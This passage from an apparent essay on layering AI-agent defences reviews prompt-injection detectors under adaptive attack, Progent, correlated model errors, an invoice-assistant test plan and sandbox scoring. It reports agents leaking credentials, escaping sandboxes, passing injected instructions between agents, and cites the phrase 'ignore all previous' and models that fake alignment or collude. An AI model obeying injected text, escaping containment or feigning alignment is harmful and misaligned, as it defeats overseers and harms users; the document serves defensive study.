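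| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded, ordinary model | Attacks that succeeded, trained model | Median attempts needed, ordinary model | Median attempts needed, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96% | 14 | 37 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 99% | 95% | 22 | 53.5 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 94% | 94% | 22 | 61 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 82% | 82% | 22 | 70 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 61% | 64% | 45 | 93 |
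| MELON (hidden check) | 95% | 84% | 13 | 77 |

The training cut the success rate of a fixed AgentDojo benchmark attack from 35% to 5%. Against the search, it stopped almost no attacks that the detectors had missed, except when combined with MELON, where it helped noticeably. This does not prove that the training and the detectors fail for the same reason, because the training was nearly useless against the search even on its own.

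After the extra training, the attacker's search needed two to six times as many attempts to find its first success, in the scenarios where it found one. This gives some protection to a company that watches its logs and cuts off a sender after a few failures, but very little to one that lets an attacker keep trying unnoticed.

Combining detectors that look for different signs of an attack might help more. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared detectors based on word patterns, on meaning and on structural signs, such as text that poses as a system message. The best detector changed from one set of test prompts to another, which suggests that the detectors have partly different weaknesses. But adding the structural signs to a strong language-model classifier brought only small gains, and only in some settings. The attacks were not tailored to the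 detectors, so the gains might be even smaller against an attacker who knew which signs to avoid.

### Rules enforced outside the model

Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL or similar designs. In these designs, the acting model writes its plan before any hostile text arrives, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. This stops attacks in a different way, but the researchers caution that such designs suit a limited range of tasks.

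Progent is another system that enforces its rules outside the model. It checks each tool call and its arguments against these rules and blocks any call that breaks them. Its developers reported that it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published a test of Progent with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, averaging the results of three runs.

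| AgentDojo tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The office tasks don't test whether Progent stops attacks, because no attack on them succeeded even without a defence. The model read the planted instructions but just answered the user's question. Excluding those tasks, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%, which is still a large reduction.

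Progent's rules run as ordinary code, but a language model writes them and can loosen them during a task. Narisetty and colleagues used the same Qwen model for this job and for the agent, so an attack that exploited one weakness in Qwen could have both misled the agent and removed the rule that should have stopped it. Their adaptive attack, which targeted the rule-writing model, did no better on average than the standard attack. They suggest that the milder wording they used to get past the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey the attack. If so, the two components had opposite weaknesses, which is the favourable case that Littlewood and Miller described for software.

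A weak attack would have produced the same result, though. The researchers tried only one adaptive template, on eight user tasks from each group, and did not try an attack that used only permitted tools. On the banking tasks, success rose from 1.9% to 3.7%. They treat this rise as noise, but it was larger than the typical variation between runs, and three runs are too few to tell whether they are right. They also work for a company that builds security tools on the same principle, and the results have not been peer-reviewed.

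With Progent in place, the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack fell from 45% to 27%, and each task needed about fifteen times as many calls to a language model. The test supports the idea that rules outside the model are harder to beat than detectors, but it cannot show how much harder, because nobody in it attacked Progent as intensively as Nasr and colleagues, who gave their search hundreds of attempts per scenario.

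Controls that work differently can still share a weakness if their developers test them in the same way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, point out that existing benchmarks mostly give the agent its whole task in the user's request, whereas real agents often have to read a file or a web page to decide what to do next. A defence that ignores such content can therefore score well on the benchmarks and fail in ordinary use. When Wang and colleagues added tasks that depend on this content and tested eight defences, none combined strong protection with good task performance and low delay. Defences that controlled the agent's actions could enforce firm limits, but some cost up to three times as much to run or refused tasks too early. Those that filtered text were cheaper but did not reliably protect against sophisticated attacks.

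### What repeated attempts reveal

Eckhardt and Lee showed that when some cases are harder than others, separately built controls fail together more often than multiplying their individual failure rates would predict. Repeated attacks on a single model can reveal whether some cases are harder than others.

In the coding results that Narisetty and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If every attempt had that same independent chance, the expected rates would be

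1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% for ten attempts, and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99% for a hundred.

The measured success rates were 33.6% after ten attempts and 63.0% after a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would be slightly higher at ten attempts and far higher at a hundred. A simple explanation is that only some test cases are vulnerable. If an attacker had a 7.5% chance per attempt in 63% of the cases and no chance in the rest, the success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as reported.

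Three figures are too few to prove that the cases divide so neatly, and a gradual spread of difficulty might fit them as well. But some kind of unequal difficulty is the natural explanation, particularly because the attackers adapted between attempts, which should have made later attempts more successful. The average for a single attempt doesn't show this variation. A company that treats 4.7% as a small risk spread evenly over all its tasks could be running some tasks where an attacker who keeps trying will almost certainly succeed.

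How hard a case is to break also depends on the attacker. The automated search used by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 attempts. It succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that they also gave to human competitors, while at least one competitor succeeded in every scenario. A person who tries a different approach may therefore break a case that withstood hundreds of automated attempts.

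Anthropic gives newer figures for Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. Attacks succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after a hundred adaptive attempts. These results are no evidence of uneven difficulty, because independent attempts with equal chances of success could produce them. A chance of exactly 0.1% per attempt would give at least one success in a hundred attempts 9.5% of the time, but the 0.1% figure is rounded, and a true rate of 0.06% would give about 6%. The results also cannot show how much the model improved since Opus 4.5, because the Opus 4.5 coding results come from a different benchmark.

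### A common cause in the user's own request

In Anthropic's phishing exercise, Claude leaked an employee's credentials in 24 of 25 runs, which is an example of failures with a common cause. All the runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't measure how often employees would fall for such a trick.

The company's model-level defences detect suspicious content by comparing it with what the user wants. The harmful instruction was part of the user's request, so all of them were liable to miss it for the same reason. A second classifier that relied on the same comparison would probably have added no protection.

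Human approval might not have helped either. Anthropic says a human contractor would have followed the same script, and an employee who had already accepted the prompt as routine would have had little reason to reject the resulting commands. The person and the model would then have failed for the same reason, even though they are different kinds of control.

Limits on files and network traffic don't share this weakness, and either one would have been enough here. But in Claude Code the two limits can fail together, because the process outside the sandbox can run a command without either of them.

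The same text also nearly became a threat to other systems. Researchers shared the working prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack so that colleagues could discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt. If a company runs several agents on the same model and lets them read the same channels, an attacker has a chance to reach all of them with one message.

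### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

A team might use one company's model to run the assistant and another company's model to check it, in the hope that the two won't fail for the same reason. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how different such models are in practice. It took several hundred models' answers to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where two models were both wrong.

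| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer, measured | Same wrong answer, if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on wrong answers more often than other models did. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. In one case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a connection between the two models.

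These percentages measure how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. A filter that only allows or blocks messages can miss an attack only by allowing it, so two filters that both miss an attack always give the same wrong answer. A defender needs to know how often two safeguards miss the same attack, which these percentages do not measure.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on a measure that answers this question, called error consistency. Let c be the share of cases in which two models are both right or both wrong, and let e be the share expected if their errors were independent. Error consistency is then

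k = (c − e) / (1 − e),

which is 0 if errors overlap only by chance and 1 if the models are always right and wrong together. For two filters that each miss a share m of attacks, a little algebra turns k into a conditional miss rate:

share of attacks the second filter misses, among those the first missed = m + k(1 − m).

If each filter misses 10% of attacks, the second filter misses 10% of what gets past the first when k is 0, and 55% when k is 0.5. With k at 0.5, 5.5% of all attacks get past both filters, compared with 1% under the product rule. A team can therefore estimate the value of a second filter from records of which test attacks each filter missed.

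Goel and colleagues extended the measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is. They found that leading models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. They also asked nine models to judge the answers of 39 others, and every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

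This matters for controls in which one model reviews another's work, such as a classifier that approves commands. Kim and colleagues explain that a model judging answers to test questions marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. A reviewing model may likewise approve a dangerous command because it would have made the same misjudgement. But neither team tested this with attacks, and both studied models that have since been superseded.

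Kim and colleagues also simulated a setup that resembles a stack of controls, in which up to 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, the chance that an applicant would get no interviews from 20 employers would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. In the simulation, about 20% of applicants got none. Some of this overlap is reasonable, because unsuitable applicants should do badly everywhere, and two employers could also draw the same model. Even so, the result shows that the product rule can be far off when a series of models makes similar judgements.

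### Weaknesses shared by training methods

Shared failures can begin earlier, in the methods developers use to make models behave safely. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) assessed seven such methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail. They describe the work as exploratory, and it relies on argument and earlier research, with no new measurements.

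Three of the methods fit easily into the way companies already train language models. One rewards answers that people rate highly, another uses ratings from an AI system that follows written principles, and the third trains a strong model on the judgements of a weaker one. By Dung and Mai's reckoning, all three could fail if

- a model's abilities grow too far or too suddenly for its supervisor to keep up;
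- the model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' aims;
- later training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, spreads to its behaviour in general;
- judging an answer is not much easier than producing one;
- good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

The two methods that use one AI system to supervise another share a sixth weakness, which is that the two systems might collude. Using all three methods together would therefore add less safety than using three independent methods.

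Dung and Mai see more promise in pairing two other methods, debate and representation engineering. In debate, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering finds and changes a model's internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It might miss a model that learned to deceive early on, but unlike debate, it does not depend on two systems not colluding. Together, the methods cover most of the seven conditions. But Dung and Mai find that both could fail if training generalises badly, and they say nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice.

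A list of shared conditions identifies possible common causes, but not how likely they are to occur or how likely every affected method is to fail when they do. For example, sudden jumps in ability could make one method fail badly and another only slightly. Dung and Mai also left out monitoring and other controls that operate after training, which they regard as promising additions because they work so differently from the methods they analysed.

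### A stack with each control tested separately

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured attack success on a system of six cooperating agents with no added defences, with each of four defences separately, and with all four together. The first adds a cryptographic signature to messages between agents. The second checks the format, length and content of everything that enters or leaves an agent. The third restricts each agent to the tools its role requires, and the fourth looks for unusual communication patterns.

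Paul and Nandy do not report conditional miss rates, but their figures can be compared with the product rule. For each type of attack, the predicted success rate is the rate without defences multiplied by the fraction of attacks that each defence left when used alone. For example, of every 19 attacks in the user's input that succeeded without defences, the content check left 8.4 and the pattern detector left 14, while the other two defences stopped none. The predicted rate is therefore 19% × 8.4/19 × 14/19, or 6.2%.

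| Where the attack enters | No added defence | Best single defence | All four, predicted by the product rule | All four, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 8.4% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Results from tools | 43% | 9.5% | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Coordination of the agents | 28% | 4.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% |

In the first three rows, the stack did better than the product rule predicts, as it would if each defence tended to catch attacks the others missed. This is plausible because the defences inspect different things. A signature check can expose a forged message whose content looks normal, and a content check can catch a bad instruction in a message with a valid signature.

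The last row is less encouraging. The pattern detector alone let through 4.5% of attacks on the agents' coordination, and adding the other three defences reduced this only to 3.4%. Together, the other three therefore missed about 76% of the attacks that got past the detector, compared with about 29% if the defences had failed independently.

These estimates are fragile. Paul and Nandy used 150 attack texts against the agents' coordination, so 3.4% is about five successes, compared with about two under the product rule. They also tested each type of attack on three language models and reported the highest success rate, which makes the figures harder to compare. Their headline result for the full stack is 4.2%, but the category figures average about 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks, and Paul and Nandy don't explain the difference.

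Paul and Nandy refined their attacks against the agents' original instructions but not against the four defences, and they expect adaptive attackers to do better.

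## Choosing layers and deciding when a control can go

A company that wants to keep its quarantine and drop some older controls can measure how much each control protects its own system. It lists what the controls depend on, switches the controls off in a test copy, and reviews every change to the handoff as a security change. The invoice assistant with its original five controls can serve as a worked example with invented figures.

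### What each control depends on

For each control, the team writes down which language model it uses, what it reads, where its settings are stored, who supplies it, who operates it and what must be true for it to work. Suppose the invoice company gives these answers.

| Dependency | Filter | Quarantined reader | Payee list | Human approval | Activity log | Shared by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
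| Model | Supplier A's small model | Supplier A's large model | None | None | None | Filter and reader |
| Input | Email text | Email text | Reader's form | Reader's form | Controller's records | Filter and reader; list and approval |
| Settings | Assistant's settings file | Assistant's settings file | Finance system | Assistant's settings file | Assistant's settings file | All except the list |
| Supplier | A | A | Accounting software firm | None | Hosting company | Filter and reader |
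| Operator | Assistant team | Assistant team | Finance clerk | Finance clerk | Assistant team | Filter, reader and log; list and approval |
| Assumption | Attacks look like instructions | The form cannot carry instructions | The clerk verifies new accounts | The clerk checks each payment | Someone reads it in time | List and approval |

More controls depend on the settings file than on anything else. One bad edit or stolen developer password could switch off four of the five. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns of a similar weakness in coding tools, which often keep their lists of permitted and forbidden commands in the project folder, where a misled agent could rewrite them. The invoice company could move its approval rules into the finance system and its log to an account that the assistant's developers cannot alter.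 The settings file would then control only the filter and the reader.

The finance clerk is a shared dependency too. If a fraudster persuades the clerk by telephone to list a new account, the same clerk will probably recognise the account later and approve the payment. The company can reduce this risk by having a different employee approve payments, on a screen that shows when the supplier's account last changed.

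Controls that look separate may also depend on the same underlying software. Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, but according to Anthropic, only two would survive if the agent gained full control of the machine's operating system. The other four run inside that system and would fail together. Anthropic deliberately kept those four simple because the outer two provide most of the protection.

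### Switching controls off one at a time

A shared dependency shows where controls might fail together, and a test shows whether they do. The invoice company builds a copy of its assistant, connects it to a fake bank and sends it 1,000 hostile invoices:

- 600 ask for payment to an account that is not on the payee list.
- 200 ask for payment to an account that a fraudster has tricked the clerk into listing.
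- 200 come from a dishonest supplier already on the list, with hidden text telling the acting model to pay the bill three times.

Suppose the filter stops 90% of the hidden instructions, the reader stops 99%, and the employee refuses half of the fraudulent payments that reach the approval screen. The testers run the whole set with each control switched off in turn. They then repeat the test with the quarantine open, so that the email text goes straight to the acting model, and assume the model obeys any hidden instruction it receives. The security company Sophos, in *Inside the Lethal Trifecta*, similarly advises teams to assume that an attacker has already bypassed the language model and to rely on controls outside it.

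| Control switched off | Successful frauds, quarantine working | Successful frauds, quarantine open |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 110 |
| Filter | 101 | 200 |
| Payee list | 400 | 410 |
| Human approval | 200 | 220 |
| Activity log | 100 | 110 |

While the quarantine works, the filter prevents about one fraud in 1,000 attempts, so a team that tested only the working system would call the filter useless. When the quarantine fails, the filter prevents 90. The payee list prevents 300 in both cases because it doesn't depend on how the acting model behaves.

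Testing one control at a time can miss controls that back each other up, so the team should also switch off groups of controls that share a dependency. If a bad edit to the settings file disables the filter, the quarantine and the approval step together, 400 frauds succeed and only the payee list stops the rest.

A fixed set of attacks also makes the filter look more effective than it is, as it did with the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, so the testers should rewrite their hidden text until it gets through. If the filter stops only 5% of the rewritten instructions, 195 frauds succeed with the quarantine open, compared with 200 without the filter.

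Developers can test a sandbox in much the same way. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 tests from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. Each test puts an agent in a container, a common type of sandbox, and asks it to fetch a file from the computer outside. The container runs inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escapes is still confined. Leading models escaped from containers with well-known configuration mistakes but failed the tests that required breaking the kernel, the core of the operating system. They did better when they were allowed to keep trying for longer.

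None of the agents in these tests found a new flaw, but that result, published in March, was soon out of date. The cryptographer Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that by late May, OpenAI's agents had used previously unknown flaws to get through their only network exit. A sandbox that passed its tests with an older model therefore needs testing again with a newer one.

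### Reviewing changes to the handoff

The notes field got into the invoice assistant because its developer treated it as an ordinary feature. A safer rule would require a second person to review any change to the handoff and the team to repeat the tests, once with the quarantine working and once with it open. The rule should cover new fields, looser validation, error messages, retries, shared folders and permitted web addresses. The team can enforce part of it automatically, for instance by having its build software reject any free-text field that the acting model can read.

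Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* similarly treats adding a permitted host or connecting a new hook (a command that runs automatically at a set moment) as a change that could break what the existing layers enforce. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* by NOFire, a company that sells AI agents, explains that such changes build up unnoticed because each exception to a boundary seems reasonable and nothing visibly fails when a team grants one too many. NOFire prefers to start with a closed boundary and grant permissions one by one, because an agent that lacks a permission stops and asks, which leaves a record.

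A handoff can also change without anyone at the company editing it. Anthropic points out that a tool hosted by another company can start behaving differently after a customer approves it. The invoice company should therefore repeat its tests when a supplier replaces the model behind the reader or updates a connected service.

### When a control can go

A team can reasonably retire a control when four conditions hold. First, the team has measured the control's conditional benefit, including with the quarantine open, and found it small. Second, it knows what burden the control imposes. Third, something else has taken over the control's other jobs, such as recording events. Fourth, the team has decided in advance when it will bring the control back, and has practised restoring it. Restoring a control can take years, as Google found with SharedArrayBuffer.

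**The filter.** Suppose the filter wrongly holds ten genuine invoices a month, and releasing them takes $80 of staff time. Each month, 20 invoices for $4,200 arrive from listed suppliers with hidden instructions. The quarantine is open 1% of the time and misses 1% of attacks while it works, so about 2% of these instructions reach the acting model, or 0.4 a month. The employee stops half. Without the filter, and counting a single payment for each invoice, the company would lose on average

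0.4 × 0.5 × $4,200 = $840 a month.

A filter that stops a share c of these instructions saves $840 × c, so it covers its cost if c is above about 9.5%. Among the detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked, only PIGuard clearly stopped a larger share, and it would cost more to run because it blocked many legitimate tasks.

If the filter does no better in the company's own adaptive tests, it can stop blocking email. It should still score each message for the log, since a run of suspicious invoices may show that someone has broken into a supplier's mailbox. Without the filter, the expected loss in a month when the quarantine is open throughout is $42,000, well above the average. The filter should therefore start blocking again automatically whenever someone changes the handoff, and continue until the new version has passed its tests. With that rule in place, it would have been blocking email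 when the notes field went live.

**Human approval** fails the test for retirement because it prevents about 100 frauds in 1,000 attempts even while the quarantine works. It is also the only control that can stop a payment to an account the clerk has listed by mistake. But the company can ask for fewer approvals, and it was a mistake to choose them by amount alone.

Suppose 100 of the company's 2,000 monthly invoices involve an account added or changed in the last 90 days, an unusually large amount or a possible duplicate. Ordinary code can identify these and send an employee about five a day, few enough that the employee can call each supplier on the number in its contract. The other 1,900 payments don't need an employee's approval. If the company finds a fraud among them in the log, it should go back to having employees approve more payments.

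Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, recommend a comparable arrangement for CaMeL. Reading low-risk data needs no confirmation, changes within the user's own files need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data, and irreversible actions such as bank transfers need approval with more than one proof of identity. They expect this to reduce careless clicking while blocking less legitimate work, but they did not test it on CaMeL.

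**The activity log.** The log should stay for as long as the assistant runs, because the other two decisions depend on it. It prevents no frauds in the test, so a team that looked only at the figures would drop it first, but without it nobody could tell that the narrower approval rule had let a fraud through. The company's mistake was to leave nobody responsible for reading it. One named employee should review it each morning, and ordinary code should send an immediate alert when the payee list blocks a payment or a supplier's account changes.

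### How published designs choose their layers

NVIDIA reached a similar compromise on approvals for coding agents. Its red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, considers three controls mandatory: blocking writes outside the project folder, any change to the agent's configuration files, and network connections to unknown destinations. The operating system should enforce these limits because an agent can start other programs that the coding tool cannot monitor.

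The agent works inside its project folder without asking for approval. NVIDIA keeps human approval for exceptions, such as connecting to an unlisted site or reading or writing a file elsewhere on the computer. The user must approve an exception each time it comes up, because a later attack may reuse a legitimate approval if the tool remembers it. Some actions stay blocked even with the user's approval, including changes to the agent's configuration and access to files on a company-wide forbidden list.

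NVIDIA also discusses an older control, lists of forbidden commands. It judges that operating-system limits should make these lists redundant, but that they may still help if someone has misconfigured the sandbox. This is the same reasoning as behind the test with the quarantine open, though NVIDIA relies on its team's experience and gives no figures.

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a looser default for its coding agent, Codex. Like NVIDIA, OpenAI blocks network access and protects configuration files. But while NVIDIA recommends blocking file reads outside the project unless the user allows them, OpenAI lets the agent read most files on the computer because programming tools need many of them. OpenAI acknowledges that the agent could read passwords stored in other folders, and warns that a compromised agent could alter a tool inside the project that the user's editor later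 runs outside the sandbox. It relies on the model's training as a further layer against such misuse.

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a design with four layers for nine agents at a technology company that serves hospitals. A sandbox called gVisor separates each agent from the computer's kernel. A separate program holds the passwords and keys and adds them to approved requests, so the agent never sees them. Network rules limit each agent to a list of destinations. The fourth layer labels untrusted text in the prompt and tells the model not to obey it. Maiti calls this layer "the most brittle" because it works only if the model follows that instruction.

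Maiti compares the design with eleven case studies from an earlier experiment on agents and assigns defences to nine of them. Six of the nine have only one layer of defence, which in three cases is the prompt layer. In one of those three, an impostor copied the owner's display name and took control of an agent. The other layers would limit what such an impostor could do, but Maiti lists no second control that would stop the impersonation.

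The design has also had less testing than its description suggests. Maiti reports on a 90-day deployment, but the dated milestones run only from 3 February to 11 March 2026. During the deployment, the agents ran on ordinary virtual machines, and the move to the full four-layer system was still planned. An audit found problems, including twelve access keys in one agent's start-up file, and the company fixed the four most serious the same day. These results show that the audit was useful, but not how well the four layers work together.

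### Scoring a sandbox layer by layer

Companies that buy a sandbox have had no common way to compare products. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, written by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes one attempt, the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy of March 2026. The taxonomy scores a product's strength on each of seven layers: separation from the host computer, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of the agent's actions, and monitoring.

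| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit |
| 1 | The program inside can ignore it |
| 2 | Software enforces it, but an operator could change it |
| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can undo it once it is on |
| 4 | The protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox |

georgebuilds' *agent sandbox taxonomy* describes a second score, from 0 to 3, for how finely a user can adjust each layer. The taxonomy also sets minimum scores for each type of threat. It treats data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. If a company combines several products, it takes the highest score at each layer. Suppose one product scores 3, 1 and 2 on those layers and another scores 1, 3 and 2. Neither passes alone, but the combination scores 3, 3 and 2 and passes.

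The method helps find layers that nobody has covered, but the scores don't account for common causes of failure. If one kernel enforces both file and network limits, each scores a 3, although a single flaw in the kernel would defeat both. Combining products may also require new openings between them, which the highest scores don't reflect.

TechRadar identifies two more gaps. The taxonomy doesn't score what happens after containment fails, such as automatic shutdown or replacement of stolen keys, or how quickly a warning reaches a person. Most of the scores for the 26 products it covers also come from documentation instead of hands-on tests. When the writer tried to score the environment that OpenAI's agents escaped, the network layer seemed to deserve a 2, the minimum score for guarding against data theft, even though that layer had failed.

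### The case for one strong wall

Each extra control adds configuration and maintenance work and can itself cause failures. In *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”* (2026), Willison describes an attack on Claude Code's auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The classifier that approves commands allowed a malicious program to start. In a few runs, Claude detected the program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the attempt.

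Maiti's design has a similar problem. The company checks its agents with another AI agent, which can log in to all nine machines. Maiti acknowledges that this access makes the checking agent the most valuable target in the fleet, and suggests replacing it with ordinary scanning software or separating the power to inspect from the power to repair.

Adding a control can also create false confidence. Tallam and Miller want to add a screen for users' requests to CaMeL, partly by looking for phrases such as "ignore all previous". In the same paper, they criticise filters that look for known attack phrases and report that they stop fewer than 30% of new attacks. A company that installed the screen could easily believe it was protected against attacks in users' requests.

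Willison prefers a sandbox with fixed rules, enforced outside the agent, to lists of safe commands, which he considers inherently unreliable. One strong control can stop more attacks than several weak ones. Three weak controls that each miss 20% of attacks together let 0.8% through, even if they fail independently. A sandbox that misses 0.1% lets through one-eighth as many. Adding one of the weak controls to that sandbox would cut the rate to 0.02% if the two fail independently, so a weak control can still be worth adding to a strong one.

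The arithmetic changes if the new control brings its own faults. Let m be the wall's miss rate, c the new control's conditional miss rate, and f the chance that the new control causes a fault that lets an attack through both. The addition helps only if, approximately,

m × c + f < m, or f < m × (1 − c).

If the wall misses 0.1% and the added control misses 20% of what gets past it, f must be below 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. Few teams could measure such a small chance of a fault. If the wall misses 1%, the limit is ten times higher. A better wall therefore needs a more reliable addition, so the complexity objection is strongest against a complicated addition to a well-tested sandbox.

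A company may not have a wall that good. Coder's chief executive thinks a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome of the OpenAI incident. But Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine could not contain a model skilled at hacking, because even a harmless feature such as a display gave the model more to attack. Anthropic rates the isolation of virtual machines as excellent only "with correct setup", and considers them more complicated than its own lighter sandbox.

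In a passage that Willison quotes, Green describes agents in separate sandboxes that left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Green expects the same thing could happen through email or shared documents, with one hijacked assistant passing an attack to the next. Stronger isolation of each agent would not prevent this while the agents can still read one another's messages.

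A sandbox also cannot stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. The Coalition for Secure AI discusses an agent that cancelled a gym reservation it should not have touched. The agent never left its sandbox and used only the access it had been granted. Even a perfect sandbox would not stop the invoice assistant from paying the wrong account.

The best additions to a strong wall are therefore simple controls that cover what the wall cannot and do little damage when they fail. The payee list, for example, runs on ordinary code and cannot make a payment. If it wrongly blocks one, a supplier is paid a day late.
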